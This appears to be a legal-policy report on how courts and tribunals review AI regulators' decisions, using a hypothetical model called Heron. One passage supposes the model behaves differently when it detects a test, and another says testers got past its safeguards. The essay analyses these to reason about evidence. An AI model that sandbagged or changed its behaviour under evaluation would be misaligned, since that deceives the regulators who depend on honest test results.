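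Kagan disagreed in her *West Virginia* dissent, arguing that Congress uses broad language because it knows it cannot foresee every problem, and that a judge who later demands specific wording takes away flexibility Congress meant to provide. AI is a strong example, since no legislator in 2018 could have written a clause about Fable 5. If a court had struck down the letter during a real attack, three unfinished bills would not have replaced it.

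Both arguments are easier to assess if we separate the danger from the remedy. Congress cannot predict which abilities will make a model dangerous in 2030 or how testers will measure them, but even after *Loper Bright* it can expressly leave those matters to an agency. Congress can already decide whether officials may shut down a model, for how long, and whether that power covers remote access. The doctrines should therefore be manageable for an agency with a modern statute. Until Congress passes one, officials must choose between doing too little about a new danger and relying on a power that a court may later find they never had.

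## Review of the agency's evidence and reasons

Even if a statute clearly lets a regulator block a model, the developer can argue that the regulator used that power carelessly. US judges usually consider this argument under arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which they assess the agency's reasoning, not whether the model is dangerous.

### What judges look for

The leading case is about car safety. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cancelled a rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that most carmakers would install automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags.

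Under the *State Farm* test, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect its findings to its decision. It fails if it relies on something Congress did not want it to consider, overlooks an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert opinion. The Court applied this test to a decision to regulate less, so courts should also be able to use it against an AI regulator that approves a model without considering a known danger, provided someone has standing to sue.

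Judges are more lenient about scientific predictions. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no harmful radiation, although nobody could be sure of that. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), decided the same month as *State Farm*, the Court upheld the assumption. The NRC had disclosed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculations. The Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

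Confining judges to the administrative record keeps them from remaking a licensing decision in a subject they have no training in. The limit applies to both the regulator and the developer, so neither can introduce a better test in court. Judges make exceptions when they see signs of bad faith, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case.

The agency's lawyers cannot supply better reasons later either. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped a utility company's managers from converting shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission relied on court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. The commission's lawyers offered a second justification, based on its experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider it because the commission had not relied on it. The commission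 then reissued the order with the second justification, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

An agency can also lose because its stated reason is not its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to protect voting rights. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court held that the evidence could have supported adding the question, but rejected the decision because the explanation was contrived.

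### Three recent rulings

In 2023 the EPA imposed a plan on 23 states whose ozone pollution drifted across their borders. It chose the emission controls that would improve downwind air most cost-effectively and assumed that every state would take part, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Commenters asked whether the same controls would make sense if some states dropped out. Courts later removed about half of the states from the plan, and the EPA had provided that it would apply unchanged to the rest.

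In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the EPA's "Good Neighbor" emissions plan. Justice Gorsuch allowed that the number of states covered might not matter, but wrote that if there was an explanation for this, "it does not appear in the final rule", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan* (2024). Justice Barrett dissented, arguing that the EPA had set its limits using national data about each industry, so losing some states would change little. She called the majority's approach "an underdeveloped theory", according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Blocks EPA 'Good Neighbor' Ozone Emission Rule*. The law firm Sidley concluded in *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* that a poor answer to comments about an agency's factual assumptions can defeat a whole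 rule.

In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the FDA's refusal to authorise flavoured e-cigarettes, part of its rejection of more than a million such products. Two manufacturers complained that the FDA had told applicants they needed no particular kind of study, then rejected their applications for lacking a randomised trial, a long-term study of users or something equally robust. An agency can change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers how people relied on the old one. The Court unanimously found that the FDA had not changed its position on scientific evidence, because its guidance had never committed it to a clear test.

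The manufacturers also cited an internal FDA memo that called the lack of such studies a "fatal flaw". The FDA said it had not relied on the memo, and the justices accepted this because the companies had not made a strong showing of bad faith. But the FDA had also called marketing plans "critical" and then declined to review them "for the sake of efficiency". It no longer disputed that this was an error, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the error was harmless. Because a developer can hardly prove that an agency abandoned a position it never clearly took, the ruling gives regulators an unfortunate incentive to keep their guidance vague.

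The Supreme Court was even more deferential in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit set the approval aside because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, and a five-justice majority told judges not to "micromanage" an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

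The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), objects that the Court never properly explained why it deferred. The statute required a "detailed" statement. After *Loper Bright*, the Court could have decided for itself what that word required, but it left the amount of detail to the agency. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasts the Court's sudden enthusiasm for deference with its recent hostility to agencies.

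Four justices (Roberts, Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh) were in the majority in both *Ohio* and *Seven County*. One way to reconcile the rulings is that the EPA left a specific question unanswered, whereas the railway board explained where it stopped its analysis and why. But the EPA also thought its explanation was sufficient. An AI regulator can lower its risk of losing in court by answering every substantial objection, though it cannot be sure how much explanation the next court will want.

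### A test that proves little

Suppose the Commerce Department refused Larkfield's model, Heron, because of a trial in which 120 novices each tried to disable a simulated electricity substation. Eighteen of the 60 who could use Heron succeeded (30 percent), compared with 12 of the 60 who had only a search engine (20 percent).

The groups are small, so the true gap is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly minus 5 to plus 25 points. About 95 in 100 intervals constructed this way contain the true value. Heron might give novices no help, or it might more than double their chances. If Heron made no difference, about one trial in four would still produce a gap at least this large in either direction.

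However, Larkfield could not treat the result as proof of safety. If Heron really added 10 points, a trial of this size would produce an interval that included zero about three times in four. The department would need about 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect.

The explanation the department must give depends first on the statute. If Larkfield has to prove that Heron is safe, as e-cigarette makers have to justify their products, an inconclusive trial probably supports a refusal. If the department has to find that Heron presents a serious risk, it must explain how this trial supports that finding.

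Courts can uphold a finding of risk without conclusive evidence. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in petrol, although the evidence about exhaust fumes was disputed, because the statute allowed the EPA to act against a danger before harm was proved. In the *Benzene* case (1980), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not first found that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. An agency may act on uncertain evidence, but it must make the finding that the law requires and acknowledge the uncertainty.

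| The department's explanation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The trial proves that Heron makes novices 50 percent more successful | Fails, because the data are also consistent with no effect |
| Heron is dangerous in the department's expert judgement | Fails, because nothing connects the trial to the decision |
| The best estimate is 10 points and the true figure could be zero or 25; one success could black out a city; a larger trial would take four months; and testers defeated the milder restrictions Larkfield proposed | Probably survives |
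| The same full explanation, but the department's lawyers first give it in court | Fails under *Chenery* |
| The same full explanation, after the department approved a rival with nearly identical results | Fails unless the department explains the difference |

The third explanation would be stronger with an estimate of how many people might try such an attack, because ten extra points matter much more if thousands of novices are likely to try than if three are. The department would also have to explain why it didn't approve Heron for a limited group of customers while it ran the larger trial.

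The classification problem in *Seven County* could arise here too. Judges defer to the department on factual questions, such as how much Heron helped novices. But whether 10 points counts as "substantial assistance" could be a legal question for the judge or a technical judgement for the department, unless Congress had expressly let the department define the term.

### Doubts about the test itself

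Larkfield's best chance to challenge the trial is in its reply to the department's notice, because objections it first raises in court will usually come too late. It might point out that a real substation has alarms and staff who would notice an intruder, or that the testers had switched off Heron's safeguards. The objections should be specific and include evidence, such as the results of a second trial with the safeguards on.

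The department would have to answer any objection that could change the result. It might reply that two of its testers got past Heron's safeguards within an hour, and put their logs in the record. That would be stronger evidence than a bare statement that determined attackers usually get past safeguards. The record should also identify the exact version of Heron, since an update during the thirty-day reply period could leave the department defending its refusal of a version that Larkfield no longer wants to sell.

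The trial is harder to interpret if Heron behaves differently when it detects a test. The 18 successes would understate the risk if Heron held back dangerous help, and overstate it if Heron helped more freely because it detected that the substation was simulated. The department cannot assume whichever possibility supports its decision.

To rely on this suspicion, the department would need evidence about Heron itself. It could repeat some of the tasks disguised as ordinary customer work and compare the answers, or include transcripts in which Heron mentions a test in its written reasoning. Without such evidence, the same suspicion would justify refusing any model, whatever its results, so a judge should treat it as speculation. If the department had the evidence, it would be making the kind of prediction that courts defer to under *Baltimore Gas*, especially if it stated how much the behaviour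 might have changed the result.

### Does strict review make agencies slow?

Explaining their decisions takes agencies time. Critics argue that courts, along with presidents and Congress, have made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies write rules slowly, drop worthwhile proposals or resort to informal guidance. They call this ossification, a term the law professor Thomas McGarity popularised in a 1992 article.

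The best-known case study is Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's 1990 book *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, about NHTSA, the agency that lost *State Farm*. NHTSA had also lost in court in 1972, when judges found that an early version of its airbag rule did not specify the crash-test dummies precisely enough. In the mid-1970s it largely turned from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars. A recall is easier to defend in court because the agency only has to show a defect, but it comes after people have bought the cars. The AI equivalent would be a regulator that gave up on general safety rules and ordered fixes after incidents.

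A history of one agency can show how court defeats might discourage officials, but not how often they do. NHTSA had other reasons for caution. For example, it had promoted a device that stopped a car from starting until people buckled up, and in 1974 Congress responded to angry drivers by banning the device.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected the 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued through public comment between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years before and after ossification supposedly set in.

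| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Rules finished within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Rules finished within a year of the proposal | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period than from the mid-1950s to 1975, and only 17 rules in the whole study took five years or longer. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for serious ossification is fairly weak. But rulemaking did become much slower, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the courts' influence from that of new statutes and White House review. Some of the extra time had benefits. In early rules, the department often dismissed public comments in a single sentence, whereas in a 1986 rule about signs in a Washington park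 it answered them in nearly 6,000 words.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study began measuring too late in the rulemaking process. He cited research on 90 EPA air-pollution rules, which took an average of four years before the formal proposal and another year and a half after it. He argued that agencies spend much of that earlier period preparing for lawsuits, though they also spend it gathering evidence they would need anyway.

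Pierce also accepted that agencies can issue most rules quickly, and narrowed the ossification claim to the hundred or so each year with the highest economic stakes. He acknowledged that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of those rules, so the evidence is weaker for them than for other rules.

Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) tracked what happened to rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. By Yackee and Yackee's account, agencies recovered at least part of their policy in all but 5 of 61 cases, often by explaining the rule better. (A review in Jotwell puts the total at 71.) This suggests that losing in court rarely ends a policy, but Jordan could not count the rules that officials never proposed because they feared a lawsuit.

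Broader data also give some support to critics of the ossification thesis. Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that they could still issue many rules fairly quickly. Connor Raso compared five agencies' output from 1996 to 2006 and found only about 8 significant guidance documents for every 100 binding rules, so agencies did not seem to be replacing rules with guidance on a large scale. However, he relied on lists the agencies published themselves. More recent research, such as *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, also considers how agencies organise rulemaking internally, another possible cause of delay.

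### Rules that age in months

AI safety rules would resemble Pierce's high-stakes rules more than a typical Interior Department rule, because the science is unsettled and the companies affected can afford to contest every assumption. Even a moderate delay could also be harmful. The July FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write their first rules on safety frameworks, but in the later period only about 40 percent of Interior's rules were ready 200 days after the proposal, not counting the time it took to draft them. Recovering from a court defeat within a year would be respectable for a grazing rule but might be too late for a rule about testing models.

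The ossification studies did not measure decisions about individual models. In its second *Chenery* ruling, the Supreme Court let agencies develop standards case by case, and the FDA's mass refusals show how quickly an agency can work that way. But developers may learn what the standard is only when they fail it. A regulator could reduce this problem by issuing a short binding rule on which dangers developers must test for, along with guidance on test methods that it updates as models change. It would still have to explain each important update.

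The law professor Mark Seidenfeld has doubted that making judicial review more lenient would be enough to speed up rulemaking. More lenient review would also make careless approvals harder to overturn, along with careful refusals.

Interim rules are a more targeted option. The APA lets an agency skip advance comment for "good cause", and in 2022 the Supreme Court accepted the approaching winter flu season as good cause in the case of the vaccine rule for health workers. An AI agency could issue a testing rule at once and take comments while developers follow it. The agency might then have little incentive to take the comments seriously, so Congress could make interim rules expire after a year unless the agency answers the comments and issues a final version. Courts should still be able to review the interim rule, because developers must obey it from the first day.

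Judges can also remand without vacatur, sending a flawed decision back to the agency but leaving it in force in the meantime. Daugirdas (2005) notes that this can keep health and safety protections in place, and that commentators see it as a way to reduce ossification. Under the D.C. Circuit's 1993 *Allied-Signal* decision, judges weigh how serious the flaw is against how much disruption setting the decision aside would cause. For example, if an agency had failed to explain one threshold in an incident-reporting rule, companies could keep reporting while the agency supplied the explanation.

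The remedy is less attractive for orders against a single company. If the department had banned Heron while it was on sale, Larkfield could win its case and still be unable to sell Heron. The department would also have little reason to hurry. A judge could reduce that unfairness by giving the department, say, 30 days to justify the ban, after which it would lapse.

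## Appeals that decide the case afresh

A merits appeal could save Larkfield from returning to the department for a new decision, because the tribunal can decide whether the regulator was right and, in some systems, replace the decision with its own. Britain has used both merits appeals and judicial review for decisions by the same technical regulator.

### Ofcom's appeals before 2017

From 2003, companies could appeal most telecoms decisions by Ofcom, the communications regulator, to the Competition Appeal Tribunal. A judge or senior lawyer normally sits there with two other members, often economists or business people. The statute required them to decide appeals "on the merits". They examined the errors the company alleged rather than starting again, and were slow to overturn a choice on which reasonable regulators could differ. But they could hear new evidence and consider whether Ofcom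 had reached the wrong answer, whereas judicial review concentrates on legality, rationality and fair procedure.

Ministers thought this standard of appeal encouraged companies to litigate. Companies appealed about one in eight of Ofcom's decisions between 2008 and 2012, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals*. Lord Keen, a law officer who spoke for the government on this part of the later Digital Economy Bill in the Lords, complained that appellants treated the standard as an invitation to remake a decision from scratch (Hansard's *Digital Economy Bill Debate*, 2017).

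The department also had figures suggesting that judicial review was much faster. The Competition Appeal Tribunal disputed them in its reply, *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals* (2013).

| Cases in the tribunal, 2008–2012 | Merits appeals | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration, government's figures | 11 months | 4 months |
| Average hearing, government's figures | 6 days | 1.5 days |
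| Average hearing, tribunal's recalculation | 2.54 days | 2.38 days |

Many of the judicial reviews concerned mergers, which the tribunal handles quickly because a deal is waiting. Judicial reviews of other decisions took 11 months, the same as merits appeals. The government had also counted 25 construction appeals as one, although nearly all had their own short hearings. It had included two exceptional disputes as well, with hearings of 37 and 29 days.

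By 2016 the government expected much less from the change. *Ofcom Appeals* (DCMS, 2016), the culture department's impact assessment, estimated a saving of about 10 percent. That would have saved Ofcom roughly £80,000 a year, since it had spent £4 million defending 12 cases lodged between 2011 and 2015. Delay was the stronger argument for the change. Ofcom had decided in 2008 to auction a band of radio spectrum, and appeals against the decision lasted eight months before the tribunal dismissed them.

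Appellants rarely won outright. Across all the UK regulators in the government's data, 7 appeals succeeded and 28 failed between 2008 and 2012, as Oxera, an economics consultancy, reported. Of 24 appeals against Ofcom from 2011 to April 2016, Ofcom won nine, had mixed results in five and lost none completely. (The rest were withdrawn or unfinished.)

But the government's lawyers also found four rulings since 2007 that might have gone the other way under judicial review. All four concerned price controls, and an expert body, the Competition Commission, had checked Ofcom's work. In two, the corrections moved about £12 million and £38.5 million from BT to rival broadband companies. Merits review seems to have mattered most where the regulator had to get a number right, and an AI regulator has to do the same when it measures a model's capabilities.

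Merits appeals can help regulators too. In 2012 the tribunal held that its full hearing had cured a procedural flaw in an Ofcom decision. On judicial review, a court would probably have sent the decision back to Ofcom. A merits appeal could similarly allow an AI regulator's ban on a dangerous model to stand despite a defective consultation.

### What happened after the change

The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the tribunal to apply judicial-review principles. From then on, the tribunal could only dismiss an appeal, or quash the decision and send it back.

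In one of the first cases under the new standard, TalkTalk and Vodafone challenged Ofcom's finding that BT lacked market power in central London. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2020) called the standard's effect on the case "small, if not minimal". EU law still required the tribunal to take due account of the merits, so it continued to form its own view of whether Ofcom was wrong. It also considered new evidence. Lawyers cross-examined only two witnesses. The tribunal worried that the standard might be discouraging lawyers from testing evidence properly, but it could not tell from one case.

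Later cases suggest that a lighter standard does not guarantee speed. In August 2022 Ofcom found that Sky had broken a rule about telling customers when their contracts were ending. The tribunal found an error in Ofcom's reasoning but dismissed Sky's appeal in September 2024. The Court of Appeal ruled in *Sky -v- Ofcom* (2025), three years after Ofcom's decision.

TikTok's appeal against a penalty has taken even longer. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, fined it £12.7 million in April 2023. In 2026 the Upper Tribunal's *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* settled only a preliminary dispute about the Commissioner's power to issue the fine, and the other issues went back to the lower tribunal. Sky's case also involved a dispute about what the law covers. A tribunal has to resolve such disputes itself under either standard, so narrowing its review of the facts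 doesn't make resolving them any faster.

Britain's experiment shows little about what a real narrowing of appeals would do, because EU law preserved much of the old approach and there were few cases to compare.

### Newer British laws

Parliament has since combined judicial review and merits appeals in different ways. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set rules for the most powerful technology companies. Companies can challenge most of its decisions only on judicial-review principles, but they can appeal penalties on the merits. The CMA brought Apple and Google under the new regime by designating them in October 2025, Legal Futures reported.

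The trade body techUK objected that in comparable British systems at least two "pairs of eyes" consider the merits of each decision (*Standard of appeal under the SMS regime*). The CMA's board and panel may challenge some decisions internally, but they belong to the body that made them.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, appeals against many of Ofcom's decisions, including penalties of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, go to the Upper Tribunal. That tribunal also applies judicial-review principles, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026). Challenges to other decisions under the act go to the High Court, where in May 2026 Meta challenged how Ofcom calculates fees and maximum penalties. The tribunal could soon matter for AI, because a law passed in April lets ministers bring more chatbots under the act.

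### American penalties and the jury

In the United States, the Constitution sometimes requires a fresh decision. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "suits at common law", the kind of case that English law courts heard with a jury.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors. After a hearing before one of its own judges, it imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury because the claim closely resembled common-law fraud and the penalty was meant to punish him, not to compensate investors. The Court distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let an agency impose penalties for breaking workplace-safety duties that the common law never recognised.

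Many expected *Jarkesy* to end other agencies' in-house penalties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued in separate appeals courts that they should have had a jury. AT&T won and Verizon lost, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026).

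On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that an FCC penalty order does not conclusively decide the case. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) notes that carriers need not pay immediately. If a carrier refuses to pay, the government has to sue to collect, and the carrier can then have a jury consider the facts afresh.

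An AI statute could copy that arrangement. The Commerce Department would announce a penalty, and Larkfield could pay or make the government prove its case. But Larkfield might spend years publicly accused while it waited for the government to sue.

If the department's penalty were final, the result would probably depend on the violation. A fine for lying to customers about Heron's test results looks like the one in *Jarkesy*, while a fine for filing an incident report late looks more like the one in *Atlas Roofing*, since no common-law claim covers late filing.

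Neither case entitles Larkfield to a jury on a shutdown order, because the order does not demand money. The July FRONTIER Act bars re-examining final orders, so a jury could decide whether Larkfield had disobeyed the order, but not whether Heron had ever been dangerous. Larkfield could argue that this leaves too little for the jury to decide, although the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Yakus*.

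### One finding in four forums

In the department's trial, 18 of 60 novices with Heron disabled a simulated substation, compared with 12 of 60 without it. Suppose the department refuses Heron because of this result and carefully explains why. Larkfield then pays for a larger trial, in which 63 of 300 novices succeed with Heron and 60 of 300 without it.

If the two trials are similar enough to combine, the estimated effect falls from 10 percentage points to 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about -3.5 to 8.5. The original refusal may have been reasonable but based on a poor estimate. Larkfield's options for challenging that estimate depend on where it is allowed to argue.

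| Forum | Can it use the new trial? | What it can correct | Expertise and expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court reviewing the refusal | Usually not | Poor reasoning, by sending the case back | Generalist judges; relatively cheap because there are usually no witnesses |
| British tribunal applying judicial-review principles | Sometimes, especially to answer or explain other evidence | Legal and serious factual errors, by sending the case back | Specialist members help; costs vary with the expert evidence |
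| Tribunal with full merits powers | Yes, unless fairness requires excluding it | The estimate itself, and perhaps the refusal | Needs members who understand model testing; likely to be expensive |
| US jury in a penalty case | Yes, if relevant to the violation | Liability for the penalty, but not the refusal | Jurors depend on opposing experts; a full trial is expensive |

The merits tribunal is the only one that could use the new trial to get Heron approved. It would need to check whether Larkfield had recruited less capable novices or set an easier task, and it might order a joint test. It would still have to decide whether an extra 2.5 successes per 100 attempts is acceptable when one success could black out a city. British tribunals usually leave such judgements to the regulator, so even a full merits appeal might not get Heron approved, and reapplying with the new trial might be quicker.

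A large developer can afford these proceedings more easily than a small one or a safety group. The 2013 consultation put the annual cost of Britain's regulatory appeals at £21.8 million, of which businesses bore £16.9 million. Ofcom wanted winners of online-safety appeals to be able to recover their costs from losers. The committee that writes the tribunal's rules first leaned towards allowing this, then decided in August 2026 that a loser should pay only for unreasonable conduct (Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Reply to Consultation*, 2026). It noted that Ofcom can recover its legal costs through industry fees. An AI regulator with similar funding could spare outsiders the risk of paying its legal costs, though they would still have to pay their own.

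### A tribunal with technical members

A specialist AI tribunal could put a judge beside people who have designed model evaluations. In the 2020 telecoms case, the two sides' experts wrote a joint statement of what they agreed on, and an economist on the panel then led the questioning of them together. For Heron, the same procedure might quickly separate a real dispute about the safeguards from confusion over which version the department had tested.

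In the same case, Ofcom's expert was its own employee, and the tribunal gave more weight to her account of what Ofcom had done than to her opinion of whether it had worked. The parties' technical briefing also strayed into disputed matters, which the tribunal had to disregard. A tribunal hearing AI appeals would need to treat evidence from the regulator's testers with similar care. Its technical members should also tell the parties if they plan to rely on their own knowledge, so that the parties can respond.

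Those members may be harder to find than economists. Many people with recent experience of frontier models have worked for one of a few developers or own shares in one, and someone who left the field three years ago may not understand the current tests. A rotating panel with strict conflict rules would be safer than permanent appointments.

There may also be too few AI cases to justify a separate tribunal. The Competition Appeal Tribunal cost £3.38 million to run in 2014–15 and gave 25 judgments. The government treated 88 percent of that cost as fixed and estimated that one more judgment would cost about £16,000. A separate AI tribunal with the same fixed costs and five judgments a year would spend around £600,000 on each. Adding AI specialists to an existing tribunal looks much more sensible.

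The NTSB's power to reconsider the FAA's factual findings is a useful model for an independent appeal body in the United States. Congress would have to design the appointments carefully, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that patent judges could not issue final decisions unless a superior appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate could review them.

### Should penalties get the fuller review?

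One compromise would allow merits appeals against penalties but only lighter review of urgent safety orders. In 2013, British judges in the Queen's Bench Division similarly distinguished findings about past competition violations, which can bring very large fines, from decisions about how companies must behave in future. They wanted to keep full appeals for the findings about past violations.

British telecoms law already has a separate rule for appeals against certain security decisions by Ofcom. In these appeals, the tribunal must apply judicial-review principles "without taking any special account of the merits" (*Disposal of appeals under section 192*).

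The distinction makes practical sense. A penalty concerns past events, and the company can keep its money until the appeal ends or get it back afterwards. A long penalty appeal like TikTok's is frustrating, but it does not by itself leave a dangerous product on sale. If a tribunal suspended an emergency order while it studied Heron for six months, the public would bear the risk.

An order can hurt a company much more than a fine. If suspending Heron costs Larkfield $10 million a day, a month's suspension costs more than many fines, yet Larkfield would get a weaker review of the suspension than of a fine. A regulator might also suspend a model because that is easier to defend than a fine.

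Allowing a merits appeal against only part of a decision creates another problem. Under the 2024 digital-markets law, a company can appeal the penalty on the merits, but not the finding that it broke a rule. The Competition Appeal Tribunal argued in 2013 that separating the two is hard to justify. If the department fined Larkfield for hiding a dangerous test result and Larkfield said it hid nothing, an appeal about the size of the fine would be little use to it. An AI law should let the tribunal reconsider the violation as well.

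The lighter standard could be temporary for safety orders. A court would quickly review an urgent suspension for legality and a rational basis, and Larkfield could bring a merits appeal if the suspension lasted longer than, say, 60 days. By then both sides would have had time to rerun the tests. The 60 days should include time under any renewed or replacement order about the same danger. Otherwise, the department could avoid the appeal by issuing a new order on day 59.

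## Secret evidence in court

Even under a generous standard of review, a developer can hardly answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. This problem is likely to be common in AI cases, because the government's cyber testing of models under Executive Order 14409 is meant to be classified.

Suppose the Commerce Department bans Larkfield's model, Heron, for two secret reasons. In a classified test, Heron wrote working code for disabling a common type of grid controller, and according to an intelligence report, a foreign group has been trying to get such code from it. Publishing the code could help someone cause a blackout, and publishing the report could expose an informant. But Larkfield needs to know which version of Heron the testers used and whether its safeguards were on.

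### Evidence that only the judge reads

In American civil cases, the government can often show classified material to the judge without showing it to the challenger or its lawyers. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) set a minimum for what the challenger must get. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four American companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy installation. President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell them in 2012. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's findings, but the judges held that it did not bar challenges to the procedure.

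Due process entitled Ralls to see and rebut the unclassified material behind the decision, as Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled to* explains, but not to see the classified material. According to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek*, the government had typically shared neither.

That November the government handed over 3,487 pages, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The order to sell stayed in place, and the two sides settled in 2015. *Ralls* would help Larkfield more if the department classified only the attack code and left the test settings unclassified, because Larkfield could then point out that the testers had used the wrong version. If the department classified the whole report, *Ralls* would not help Larkfield get any of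 it.

Section 1327 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code (*Public Contracts*), which governed Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit, has stricter secrecy rules. The challenger gets the unclassified record, except for privileged material. The government gives classified material, privileged law-enforcement information and anything derived from foreign-intelligence surveillance only to the judges, who may never release it to the challenger. The judges may also rely on the classified filing to uphold an order, apparently even if the public record offers little support for it. If Congress copied this section into an AI law, Larkfield's lawyers could not read the Heron test even with top-secret clearances.

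The state secrets privilege works differently. It removes the evidence from the case, so the judge cannot rely on it either. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

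The privilege can also prevent a court from deciding a dispute at all. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors argued that the Navy had delayed their work on a stealth aircraft by withholding what it knew about the technology. The Supreme Court concluded that no court could try that argument without exposing secrets, so it left both sides where they stood. The ruling concerned government contracts, and a court need not extend it to regulation. If a court did extend it to Larkfield's case, the ban would stay in force.

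A judge who reads secret evidence alone can use it to decide the case, but hears nobody argue against it. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has the same problem, since it usually hears only from the government. Since 2015, Congress has required that court to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judges find that inappropriate. The court may also appoint technical experts. These advisers assist the judges and do not represent the person under surveillance. In an AI case, though, even a neutral engineer could ask how many attempts the testers made before Heron produced working code.

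Judges can also decline to use the secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government filed classified material that TikTok and its lawyers could not see, but the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed that choice, writing that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. A regulator that can make its case publicly should do so, because relying on a sealed file gives the challenger another ground for contesting the order.

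### Special advocates in Britain

In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can represent a party that is excluded from a hearing on secret evidence. The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) describes these hearings, which a minister can ask a court to allow under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The judge and the special advocate see the sensitive documents. The advocate can argue that the government should release or summarise particular documents, and can challenge the rest before the judge. But once they have read the secret material, they need permission to discuss the case with the party or its ordinary lawyers.

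In the UK government's 2022 *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*, Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, concluded that the procedure was meeting Parliament's aims and that most cases that used it could not otherwise have gone ahead or would have ended in settlement. It had also helped people suing the government. The Campaign Against Arms Trade won a 2019 appeal over arms exports to Saudi Arabia because closed documents rebutted the usual presumption that officials had acted properly. One of its lawyers thought the claim would probably have failed without them.

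Ouseley also found that the procedure made cases much longer and that special advocates badly needed more trained support staff. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments until the government fixed the defects, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The advocates' pay scale had not changed since 2001.

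The next month, the government accepted 16 of Ouseley's 20 recommendations but refused to let special advocates attend settlement talks. It argued that such talks rarely depend on the secret material and are usually held in rooms that are not secure. Angus McCullough, a leading special advocate, objected in *Washed-up* (2024) that even the accepted recommendations lacked dates and concrete steps. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025) has since agreed a rule, planned for April 2026, that would let special advocates file their own closed statement of the case.

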